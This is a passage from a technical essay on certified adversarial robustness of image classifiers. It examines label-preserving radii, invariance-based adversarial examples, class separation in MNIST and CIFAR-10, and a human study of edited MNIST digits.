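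Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's MNIST network, trained for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. Their attack changed the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained clear. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. The background changes were so large in every ℓp distance that a ball of that size around the original would contain images of other digits, so no certificate on such a ball could cover this attacker and also satisfy premise 2.

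An attacker's limit can sometimes be a distance. Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier spam-filter work that capped the number of features an attacker could change (an ℓ0 budget) and gave a realistic reason for the cap. In such cases, the budget comes from facts about the attacker, and an evaluator can compare it with ε*(x).

### The fixed distance as a benchmark

Part of the reply to this criticism comes from Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the paper that introduced fixed budgets and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. In the critique, they explain that the fixed ball was originally meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Researchers can check a classifier automatically only on inputs whose labels they know. If a small change never alters the label, every labelled picture supplies labels for a whole ball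 of new inputs. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, even if no present-day attacker is limited to such changes.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a measurable goal helped the field grow, but they think the hope behind it has failed. The best defences optimise the chosen distance directly, and their robustness does not seem to extend to other kinds of change. Defences also turned out to be hard to evaluate, and later work showed that 18 published ones were weaker than reported. Certificates remove much of the difficulty of evaluation.

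The reply successfully defends the use of fixed distances in research. A benchmark radius does not have to match what people notice or what attackers can do, but it must still stay below ε*(x), because label propagation is the same assumption as premise 2. At a larger radius, the benchmark assigns the wrong label to some inputs and penalizes classifiers that label them correctly.

Goodfellow also proposes weighting accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. The critique reproduces an example in which a network trained by adversarial logit pairing is a better choice than an undefended one only if an attacker who follows the benchmark's rules is present at least 7.1% of the time. This calculation scores altered pictures by their original labels, so it also relies on premise 2.

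### What a dataset can show about ε*(x)

A labelled dataset gives an upper bound on ε*(x). Let z be the nearest example to x with a different label. Changing x into z gives it a different true label, so the smallest change that does this can be no larger:

ε*(x) ≤ ‖z − x‖.

The bound requires both labels to be right. If someone mislabelled z, the distance between the two pictures has no bearing on ε*(x).

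Adding examples to a dataset can lower the upper bound on the distance from x to the nearest picture with a different label, but no dataset, however large, gives a lower bound. A much closer picture with a different label may exist that nobody has photographed or drawn.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates the gap with a toy problem. The 5 × 5 version of the problem has ten pictures, five with a single vertical line and five with a single horizontal line. The lines have brightness 1 and the background has brightness 0. A small amount a, here 0.02, is then added to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtracted from every pixel of the horizontal ones. Two rules now label all ten pictures correctly. One checks the direction of the line, and the other checks whether the pixel values add up to more than 5.

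The two rules give very different label-preserving radii:

- If the true label depends on total brightness, lowering every pixel of a vertical picture by 0.02 is enough to reach the boundary. That change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1.
- If the true label is the direction of the stronger line, the vertical line has to fade while a horizontal one appears. The two are equally strong after a change of length about 1.4.

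The nearest picture of the other class is about 2.8 away under both rules. The ten pictures and their labels are also the same, so we can't tell from them whether ε*(x) is 0.1 or 1.4 until someone specifies what the label means.

Fawzi and colleagues regard direction as the more relevant rule because it is what people see. They also suggest that, of two classifiers with similar accuracy, the more robust one has learned the stronger concept. That is reasonable if the labels refer to direction, but if they refer to brightness, the more robust classifier has learned the wrong rule and its robustness extends beyond ε*(x). Their measure of robustness is the same in both cases because, as they note, it does not depend on the true labels.

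### The midpoint limit

Distances between examples put a firm limit on certificates. If x and z have different true labels and lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can label both correctly and have both certified at radius ε.

The proof uses the midpoint m = (x + z)/2, the picture obtained by averaging the two pixel by pixel. Its values stay between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input, and its distance from each picture is

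‖m − x‖ = ‖m − z‖ = ‖x − z‖/2 ≤ ε.

The midpoint m therefore lies in both balls. If the classifier labels x and z correctly, certificates at both points would require it to give m the label of x and also the label of z. These labels differ, so the two certificates cannot both hold. A constant classifier can be certified at both points, but it mislabels one of the two pictures, which then does not count towards certified accuracy.

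If people can read the midpoint between x and z as a digit or an object, its label differs from that of x or z. At least one of the two therefore has a label-preserving radius ε* of at most half the distance between them.

On MNIST, the reported minimum ℓ2 distance between digits is 3.24, which fits Wong and colleagues' remark that their budget of 1.58 is roughly half of it. Assuming that the closest pair has different labels, no classifier can be correct and certified on both digits at a radius of 1.62 or more. *MACER* (2020), which trains smoothed classifiers to have larger certified radii, reports results above that radius, with a certified accuracy on MNIST of 45% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, 36% at 2.00 and 28% at 2.25, all with σ = 1.00. These figures are consistent with the limit, which only rules out certifying both digits of a differently labelled pair closer than twice the radius. But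 at each of these radii, premise 2 fails for one digit of the closest pair if people can read the midpoint, and the distances do not show how many other digits are affected.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, Mądry and colleagues' uniform grey picture lies in the ball around every input, so every input certified at that radius must get the same label as the grey picture. Certified accuracy can then count inputs from at most one class, so it cannot exceed about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

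The limit extends from one pair to a whole dataset. Suppose that 1,000 test inputs include 100 separate pairs, and the two inputs in each pair have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. No classifier can be certified correct on both inputs in a pair, so certified accuracy is at most 90%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) matches up as many such pairs as possible to find the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) calculates the minimum error for two classes by finding the optimal way to transport one class onto the other, and compares it with the error of trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

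### Class separation in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that these lower bounds are zero on standard datasets for the usual budgets. Their measurements suggest why. In four datasets, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two examples with different labels, both within the training set and between test and training examples. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half the training separation, which is the radius at which the midpoint limit first excludes a pair.

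| Dataset | Budget Yang and colleagues used | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

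The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training examples, because the dataset contained one image twice with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had similar faults. The larger MNIST budget of 0.4 exceeds 0.369, so no classifier can be both correct and certified at 0.4 on every training digit.

Yang and colleagues then prove that if every pair of examples from different classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier returns the class of the example nearest to the input. When an attacker moves an example by less than r, it stays less than r from its own class and more than 2r − r = r from every other class. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets, and that current training methods cause the trade-off seen in practice.

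The distances in the table are upper bounds on ε*(x), but premise 2 needs a lower bound. The table is therefore not evidence for premise 2 at 8/255, even though the closest CIFAR-10 examples from different classes are almost seven times that far apart. The theorem does not supply a lower bound either, because it uses the constant-in-the-ball definition and so assumes premise 2.

Two gaps separate the measurements from the premise. The first is between the pictures in a dataset and all the pictures that could have been collected the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that dogs that look like cats may exist but mostly do not occur in these clean datasets. The second is between the pictures that could have been collected and all the pictures that people can label. An attacker's pictures do not come from the process that produced the dataset, so knowing that process perfectly would not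 close this gap. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the altered digits they made.

The MNIST classes are far enough apart for Yang and colleagues' theorem to apply to the training set at a radius of 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found that people gave 21 of 100 test digits a new label after an automated search altered them within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3.

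Two images can also easily be far apart in ℓ∞ distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of those values differs by at least that much. Photographs of different scenes nearly always differ by more than this in at least one value, even if they belong to the same class, such as frogs.

### Correcting certified accuracy for label changes

If an evaluator knows a classifier's certified accuracy and how often premise 2 fails, two short inequalities limit how many inputs the classifier handles correctly. For a test set and a radius ε, let

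- c be the certified accuracy at ε, and
- v be the share of inputs with ε*(x) ≤ ε, meaning that some change within the budget gives them a different true label.

Start with the certified inputs and remove every input whose label can change. At worst, all the inputs removed were certified, so the share left is at least c − v. For each of these, the output is constant, it is right at the centre, and no picture in the ball has a different label. Therefore:

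**At least c − v of the inputs are classified correctly throughout the ball**, leaving aside pictures that have no label.

The second inequality concerns inputs that are certified and also have a label that can change. The two groups have a combined size of c + v. If that exceeds 1, they must overlap by at least the excess. In the overlap, the classifier provably returns the original label for every picture in the ball, while at least one of those pictures has a different true label. Therefore:

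**At least c + v − 1 of the inputs have a certain error inside the ball.**

For example, with c = 0.9 and v = 0.3, at least 60% of inputs are right throughout and at least 20% are certain to have an error. The remaining 20% could belong to either group, depending on how many certified inputs are among those whose labels can change. An evaluator can narrow this range by checking the certified inputs for label changes and counting the overlap.

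v is difficult to measure. To show that an input's label can change, someone has to produce an altered picture within the budget that people agree has a new label. If the search fails, such a picture may still exist. For MNIST at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' automated search changed the label of 37% of the digits they tried, while editing by hand changed 88% of a second random sample. Samples of 100 and 50 digits leave a sampling error of several percentage points in either direction, far too small to explain the difference.

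A human test therefore tends to underestimate v. An underestimate makes c + v − 1 too low, so it is still a valid lower bound on the share of inputs with a guaranteed error, but it also makes c − v too high, so the evaluator claims more correct balls than the evidence supports. A dependable value of c − v needs an upper bound on v, which requires showing for enough inputs that no change within the budget alters the label. Certification methods prove such statements about networks by analysing their weights or outputs, but no comparable method exists for a panel of people.

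## The argument that one radius cannot prevent both kinds of error

Suppose an evaluator could measure ε*(x) exactly and certify every input at a radius just below it. Each certificate would then support a claim that the classifier is correct inside its ball. Tramèr and colleagues argue that many pictures with the same label as x would still lie outside the ball, where the classifier may get them wrong. A larger ball would include those pictures, but also pictures with other labels. They conclude that training a classifier to be robust at one radius cannot prevent both sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples.

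The argument holds for the training objective under study, but it does not show that every classifier must make one error or the other. It also relies on a property of distances that a certificate does not require.

### The two definitions

Let f be a classifier, O the label oracle, and x an input that f labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y. Let x* be a changed input with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget.

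- x* is a **sensitivity-based adversarial example** if f(x*) ≠ y although O(x*) = y.
- x* is an **invariance-based adversarial example** if f(x*) = y although O(x*) is neither y nor ⊥.

Tramèr and colleagues leave the condition O(x*) = y out of their formal definition of a sensitivity-based adversarial example and instead state it as an assumption about ε. The omission matters once ε exceeds ε*(x). If a change within the budget turns a three into a five, a classifier that labels the image "five" is correct, but the image still meets the formal definition of a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

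*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of an invariance-based example and defined it more broadly. Its definition requires x* to produce the same values as x at some chosen stage of the network, which can be a hidden layer, the final scores or the predicted label. Inputs that agree at a hidden layer also agree at every later stage, so an early match is the hardest to achieve. The definition also sets no limit on the size of the change from x to x*.

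Tramèr and colleagues look only at the predicted label at this stage, so they need to limit how far an attacker can move from the original picture. Without a limit, an attacker who starts from an eight could submit any unaltered picture of another digit that the classifier misreads as an eight. That is an ordinary test error, and it doesn't show how the classifier behaves near the original picture.

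The unlimited version is more informative when applied to scores. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which can run backwards from its output values to a picture. It outputs the class scores and a large set of leftover values that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one ImageNet picture with the leftover values from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the first picture's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as standard ones, with an error of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18. A gradient-based search also produced near-matches of the same kind on an ordinary ResNet-152.

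Those networks had no special training for robustness. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which robust training instead made it hard to find two pictures with different true labels and similar scores. They consider this separate from their own results, because a network can give two pictures different scores and still assign both the same label. A certificate covers the predicted label within a bounded distance, so their narrower definition is the right one here.

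Both definitions can describe the same mistake. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a five as a three. The picture is a sensitivity-based example if someone made it by altering a correctly classified five, and an invariance-based example if they made it by altering a correctly classified three. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a change of reference. Under a perturbation budget, the name depends on which starting picture lies within ε. The score also depends on the starting picture, because an evaluation that uses original labels counts the prediction as wrong if the search started from the five and correct if it started from the three.

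### Misaligned distances

A distance is aligned with the label oracle if, for every input x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. Otherwise it is misaligned.

In a CIFAR-10 picture of a distant aeroplane in a plain sky, the aeroplane might fill a patch of 4 × 4 pixels and differ from the sky by 0.2 in every colour value. The table compares three edits to such a picture, assuming that every value stays between 0 and 1.

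| Edit | Label afterwards | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole picture by 0.1 | Aeroplane | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Darken one pixel of sky by 0.5 | Aeroplane | 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Repaint the patch as sky, a change of 0.2 | None | 48 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In ℓ2 distance, the brightened picture is four times as far from the original as the picture without an aeroplane. It is also farther in ℓ0 distance. In ℓ∞ distance, the brightened picture is closer, but the picture with a single dark pixel is farther, so all three distances are misaligned.

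An empty sky has no label in this task, so the repainted picture is not an invariance-based example. The patch would have to show another object, such as a bird. In an ImageNet example from Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), turning a tennis ball into a strawberry took a change of ℓ2 length 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph had length 24.3. They concede that the label of the edited photograph is open to dispute, because the photograph contains two objects.

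In fact no standard distance can be aligned for any realistic image task. Start with a picture of a frog and turn it into a lorry by moving one colour value at a time by one brightness step. At some step the label stops being "frog". The last frog and the next picture differ by one step in one value, which is the smallest difference two image files can have in any of the three distances. Alignment would require every other frog picture to be closer still to that last frog, and none can be. (A panel's votes would shift gradually along the way, but any rule for turning votes into a label has a cut-off somewhere.)

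### Below and above the label-preserving radius

The trade-off follows in four steps, for an input x at which the distance is misaligned.

1. Let x₂ be the nearest picture to x that belongs to a different class. Its distance from x is ε*(x).
2. Some picture x₁ has the same label as x but lies farther away than x₂.
3. If ε is below ε*(x), the ball contains neither picture. Robustness within the ball places no condition on f(x₁), so the classifier may get x₁ wrong, which is a sensitivity-based error.
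4. If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. A classifier that is robust throughout the ball gives x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance-based error.

The toy task of sorting four-pixel pictures into "bright" and "dark" shows both outcomes. People call a picture bright if its pixels sum to more than 1.8. The picture (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) sums to 2.0, so ε*(x) is 0.1 in ℓ2 distance.

Suppose the radius is 0.08 and a classifier outputs "bright" if the pixel sum is above 1.8 and the first pixel is below 0.6, and "dark" otherwise. Within the ball, the sum stays above 1.8 and the first pixel stays below 0.3, so the output is constant and correct. But the picture (0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), at a distance of 0.5 from the original, is brighter, and the classifier labels it "dark".

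The original toy classifier labels an input "bright" if its values sum to more than 1.5. At a radius of 0.25, it makes the invariance-based error described earlier when given the input (0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3).

When the radius is above ε*(x), any classifier that meets the robustness requirement must make an error, whereas below ε*(x) an error is only possible and depends on the data. If (0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) were a test picture, the classifier with the odd condition on the first pixel would get it wrong and score lower. A dataset that covers more of the labelled pictures leaves fewer places where a classifier can be wrong unnoticed.

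### A perfect classifier makes neither error

A classifier that agrees with the oracle on every labelled input has no adversarial examples of either type at any distance, because its prediction changes exactly when the true label does. In the toy task, this classifier is the rule that labels a picture "bright" when its sum is above 1.8, and it classifies both of the troublesome pictures correctly.

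The trade-off therefore limits the training objective. At a radius of 0.08, the perfect rule and the rule with the odd condition both satisfy the objective, so the objective gives no reason to prefer either. At 0.25, the perfect rule fails because it changes its answer inside the ball, while the rule with the threshold of 1.5 passes.

The change can be abrupt. For example, suppose two equally common inputs lie on a line, one at 0 labeled "dark" and one at 1 labeled "bright", and the true boundary is at 0.5. At a radius of 0.49, the correct rule has a robust error of 0% and a constant classifier has 50%. At 0.51, the balls around both inputs cross the boundary, so the correct rule's robust error rises to 100% while the constant classifier's stays at 50%.

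Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove general results on both sides of this jump for tasks with two classes. If at most a share η of the data lies within a distance r of the decision boundary of the most accurate possible classifier, then the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius r has an ordinary error at most η higher. So a radius that suits the data lowers accuracy only slightly. But for some cleanly separated distributions, they show that exceeding the suitable radius even slightly makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of the data.

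The suitable radius also varies from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes two points close to the other class and a third far from it. With a large common radius, no classifier can be both accurate and robust at the close pair, while a small one leaves the third point less robust than it could be. Choosing a radius for each input would solve this problem but not misalignment. Even a ball that stops just short of x₂ excludes x₁, because x₁ is farther from the center.

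Another response is to change the objective to the exact-in-the-ball definition, under which the perfect classifier always has zero error. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, when the budget covers the whole input space, the classifier that minimises this error is the true labelling rather than a constant function. But this objective needs the true labels of perturbed inputs, which a dataset does not supply.

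Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, likewise blame the usual objective for the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They call its demand for a constant output "an overcorrection towards smoothness" and propose local equivariance instead, meaning that the output should change as the correct answer changes. Networks trained with their objective reached the top ranks of RobustBench, which is good evidence that the objective is practical. But RobustBench scores every altered picture against its original label, so one cannot tell from the ranking whether the networks make fewer invariance-based errors.

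A perfect classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof that accurate and robust classification is possible for many tasks, since people supply the labels and small changes do not affect their answers. It warns that this does not mean a learning algorithm can find such a classifier from data, even when ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve, and argues that robust classification needs more data.

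### Why an aligned distance is as hard as the task

If misalignment causes the trade-off, a better distance might remove it. Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, by showing how to construct each from the other.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Collect one labelled example from each class, and give any new input x the label of the closest example. Exactly one of the examples shares x's true label. By alignment it is closer to x than all the others, so the label is always right. For ten digits, ten labelled pictures would be enough to classify every possible picture of a digit. (Tramèr and colleagues reach this point through limits of sequences of inputs, but the direct comparison is sufficient.)

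In the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect classifier f. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because f is perfect, two inputs are at distance 0 if they have the same true label and at distance 1 if they don't, so this distance is aligned.

This second construction would be useless for certification, because a ball of radius 0.5 around a picture of a frog would contain every picture of a frog and nothing else. To certify a classifier on that ball, an engineer would have to prove that it recognises them all, which is the original problem.

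Lemma 4 rules out only a distance that never puts pictures in the wrong order. A misaligned distance can still make far fewer of these errors than ℓ2 distance does, and researchers have tried to build distances closer to human perception.

### Alignment everywhere or only near the data

Alignment must hold for every triple of inputs, including pictures unlike any in a dataset. The frog that is one brightness step from losing its label is such a picture, and it was enough to show that no standard distance is aligned. A certificate for an input x requires much less than alignment. Every picture with a different label must lie outside the ball, but other pictures with x's label can be at any distance.

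Suppose the smallest change that gives the aeroplane picture a different label has an ℓ2 length of 1.4. A certificate at radius 0.5 is then valid evidence of correctness throughout its ball, even though ℓ2 distance is badly misaligned. The certificate still doesn't cover brightening the picture by 0.1, a change 11 times as long as the radius. An engineer who needs robustness to changes in lighting has to establish it by other means.

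Yang and colleagues prove that well-separated classes allow an accurate and robust classifier, and their proof also uses only distances near the data. They support this result with proof-of-concept networks that were accurate and robust on some of the image datasets.

Misalignment elsewhere in the input space therefore does not necessarily prevent robustness around the data, but both results assume that labels stay the same near the data.

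A small radius may not fully prevent invariance-based errors either. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that training networks at modest perturbation budgets made them more prone to these errors at larger budgets.

### Each error alone on two spheres

Researchers can check these claims exactly on a synthetic task with known labels. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and labelled each point by the sphere it came from.

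The ℓ2 distance is misaligned here, since opposite points on the inner sphere are 2 apart while the outer sphere is 0.3 away from each of them. Yet a perfect classifier exists, and Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained one. They used a small network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check from its weights whether the boundary ran between the spheres in every direction. It did after they trained the network on about 50 million freshly sampled points, using an ordinary objective with no robustness term. When they trained the same network on a fixed set of one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but the boundary was in the wrong place in most directions and adversarial examples existed.

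In a 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues used the spheres to separate the two errors. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, computes the length of the rest and compares it with a threshold halfway between the two groups, at about 1.14. It classifies almost all random test points correctly, because 10 coordinates usually contribute only 2% of the squared length.

An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can keep the 490 visible coordinates fixed and increase the hidden ones until the point lies on the outer sphere. The classifier still outputs "inner" because the visible coordinates haven't changed. For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.70. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the visible coordinates below the threshold and increase the hidden ones to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier's output changes to "inner".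 This typically takes a change of length 0.47.

The classifier never calls an inner point "outer", because a point on the inner sphere has a total length of 1, so its visible part can never exceed 1.14. All of the classifier's mistakes are therefore outer points that it calls "inner". These are sensitivity-based examples if the attacker starts from the outer sphere and invariance-based examples if the attacker starts from the inner one. An evaluator who tested only inner points, kept the altered points on the inner sphere, and looked only for changes of prediction would find no errors at any budget. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that unbalanced test data could hide failures in this way.

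### Overly robust features

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary test data even when its certified radius exceeds ε*(x). The training data must contain no examples that contradict the excessive robustness, which is easy when the dataset covers only a small part of what people can label. The robustness must also carry over to new test inputs, so the data must contain an overly robust feature, one that predicts the label and persists through changes large enough to alter the true label.

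They suggest an example from MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count presumably doesn't help much in telling whether a digit in general is an eight, since people write with thick and thin pens. But it predicts eights fairly well in MNIST, where the digits have been centred and cleaned up. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 also leaves the count the same, because blank pixels stay below one half and inked ones stay above it.

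Their formal model has two classes, −1 and +1, and three groups of features:

- x₁ is half the true label, so it is −0.5 or +0.5. The oracle looks only at the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is −1 or +1. It equals the true label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- x₃ to x₍d+2₎ are d noisy features. Each has an average of 1/√d in the direction of the true label and a variance of k.

The constant k describes how clean the data are. In the world at large, k might be 100, and x₂ then matches the oracle's label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Removing unusual inputs when assembling the dataset lowers k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the oracle's label 95.5% of the time.

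Suppose one classifier outputs the sign of x₁ and another outputs the sign of x₂. An ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99 cannot alter the sign of x₂, so the second classifier has a certified radius of 0.99 at every input. But a change just above 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁ and with it the true label. The table gives each classifier's accuracy against the worst change within the budget, leaving out labelling mistakes.

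| ℓ∞ budget | Sign of x₁, original labels | Sign of x₂, original labels | Sign of x₁, true labels | Sign of x₂, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% | 100% | 0% |

At budgets up to 0.5, the standard score ranks the classifiers correctly. At larger budgets, it gives the perfect classifier 0% and the other one 95.5%. Every input's true label can change within these larger budgets, so the second classifier's certified accuracy of 95.5% is also the share of inputs for which it is guaranteed to make an error somewhere inside the ball.

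Tramèr and colleagues state in their Lemma 7 that the x₂ classifier has accuracy above 1 − α/2, or 95% in this example. The proof leaves out the labelling mistakes that their model includes. If a share δ of the dataset's labels is wrong, the accuracy becomes 0.955(1 − δ) + 0.045δ. With 1% of labels wrong, it is 94.5%, slightly below the stated bound, which holds only if δ is less than 0.5%. The correction is too small to affect the argument.

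A related claim, Lemma 6, has a larger gap. It states that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is vulnerable to tiny changes, proportional in size to 1/√d, because it gives some weight to the noisy features. But in the model as written, x₁ reveals the true label exactly and the labelling mistakes are random, so the other features add no information. The most accurate classifier therefore uses x₁ alone and resists every change smaller than 0.5.

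The claim can still hold if x₁ is hard to learn, an alternative that Tramèr and colleagues mention in a footnote. A classifier might then have to add up the noisy features. With 10,000 of them and α = 0.1, the sign of the sum is right 83% of the time. Moving each feature by 0.02 against the label reduces this to 17% without changing any true labels. One classifier trained on this dataset can therefore be too sensitive, while another is too invariant.

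Real networks do learn to depend on whatever feature predicts the label most easily. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST training picture, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training data, but its error rose to 73.8% on test pictures without the pixel, although the digits had not changed. The experiment did not involve robust training, but it shows that a network can largely ignore the content that people use when something else in the data also predicts the label.

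More data from the same source would not necessarily help. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with strings of bits whose first two bits are always equal. Suppose the true labelling rule is equally likely to be "the label is the first bit" or "the label is the second bit". Both rules fit the data, however many strings it contains, but they disagree once an attacker flips one of the two bits. Averaged over the two rules, any classifier learned from such data has an exact-in-the-ball error of at least 50% when the attacker can flip one bit.

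Data that break the link between the feature and the label would help. In the model of Tramèr and colleagues, someone who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can replace it with random values in the training and test data. The x₂ classifier then scores 50%, as does the best possible classifier at any budget above 0.5, so no classifier can score high at an excessive radius. This remedy requires someone to know already which features should not matter. For handwritten digits, small rotations and shifts are obvious candidates, but the complete list is as hard to write down as the oracle itself.

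## The MNIST classifier certified at 0.4

Tramèr and colleagues tested a published MNIST network with certificates for 87% of the test digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius and asked people to read them. People often saw a different digit from the original, but the network nearly always gave the same answer as before.

The study used MNIST because it was then the only vision dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for research on defences, because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. But those properties also make it the dataset on which a defence based on ℓp distance has the best chance of working.

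### How the network got its certificates

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained the network with CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds in two passes. The forward pass is ordinary interval bound propagation. The backward pass works from the output to the pixels, replacing each activation function with straight lines above and below it. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true label's score minus the score of a given other label. The minimum of a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to compute, and if it is positive for every other label, the certificate holds.

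Interval bounds are very loose early in training, which often makes training diverge. The tighter backward bounds keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues then phase out the backward bounds, so the finished MNIST networks rely on interval bounds alone. At a radius of 0.4, their largest networks had verified errors between 12.06% and 12.74%, depending on the training schedule, compared with 15.01% for Gowal and colleagues.

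A 200-step attack at the same radius produced errors between 9.47% and 10.39%, so the bounds are fairly tight. These networks give the original label throughout the ball for at least 87% of test digits.

Zhang and colleagues describe verified error as a guaranteed upper bound on test error under any ℓ∞ change within the budget. That is true if the original test label is still correct for every altered digit.

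### Searching for a new digit inside the ball

Labels from people are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made a single set of altered digits without consulting any network, then used it to test all of them. Their search for an ℓ∞ change to a digit x has four steps:

1. Take training digits from chosen other classes. A one, for example, is always paired with a seven or a four.
2. Make transformed copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. These changes should not affect which digit a person reads.
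3. Find the copy closest to x.
4. Move the pixels of x towards that copy, as far as the budget allows.

At a budget of 0.4, a pixel inked only in the old digit can fade from 1 to 0.6, and one inked only in the new digit can rise from 0 to 0.4. A person may now read the new digit, but rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 still recovers the old one. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier that rounds every pixel before passing the picture to a network. They show pairs of pictures, such as a one and a four, that look clearly different to a person but become identical after rounding.

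The ℓ0 search limits the number of changed pixels, so it needs an extra step to remove unnecessary changes. It marks the pixels where x and the chosen copy differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters, and tries changing every combination of clusters. In one example, an eight and a nearby three differ in three clusters, which gives eight combinations, and changing one cluster is enough to turn the eight into a three. A network trained to generate digits scores how plausible each candidate is, so nobody has to inspect them all. Removing the unnecessary changes halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful edits changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

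One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. A person can use the budget more cleverly than the search does. At 0.4, they can fade an unwanted stroke to 0.6 and raise the background around it to 0.4, which cuts the contrast from 1 to 0.2. At 0.3, the same edit leaves a contrast of 0.4. This difference may help explain why hand editing worked so much better at the larger budget.

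### What 40 people read

Forty people each classified 50 unaltered digits and 50 randomly selected edits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a label other than the original.

| Edit | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

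The raters were reliable on unaltered digits. They all agreed on the label for 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The automated rates are uncertain because the published counts conflict. For the ℓ0 edits, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 version reports 48, 34 and 18 in its text, but 55% with a new label in its table. For the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3, the figure in that version is 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The most likely explanation is that the lower counts apply the 70% rule, while the higher ones include every edit whose most common answer was a new digit. If so, the 37% at 0.4 may also be too high under the 70% rule. For the 88%, Tramèr and colleagues state that at least 70% of raters agreed on the new label.

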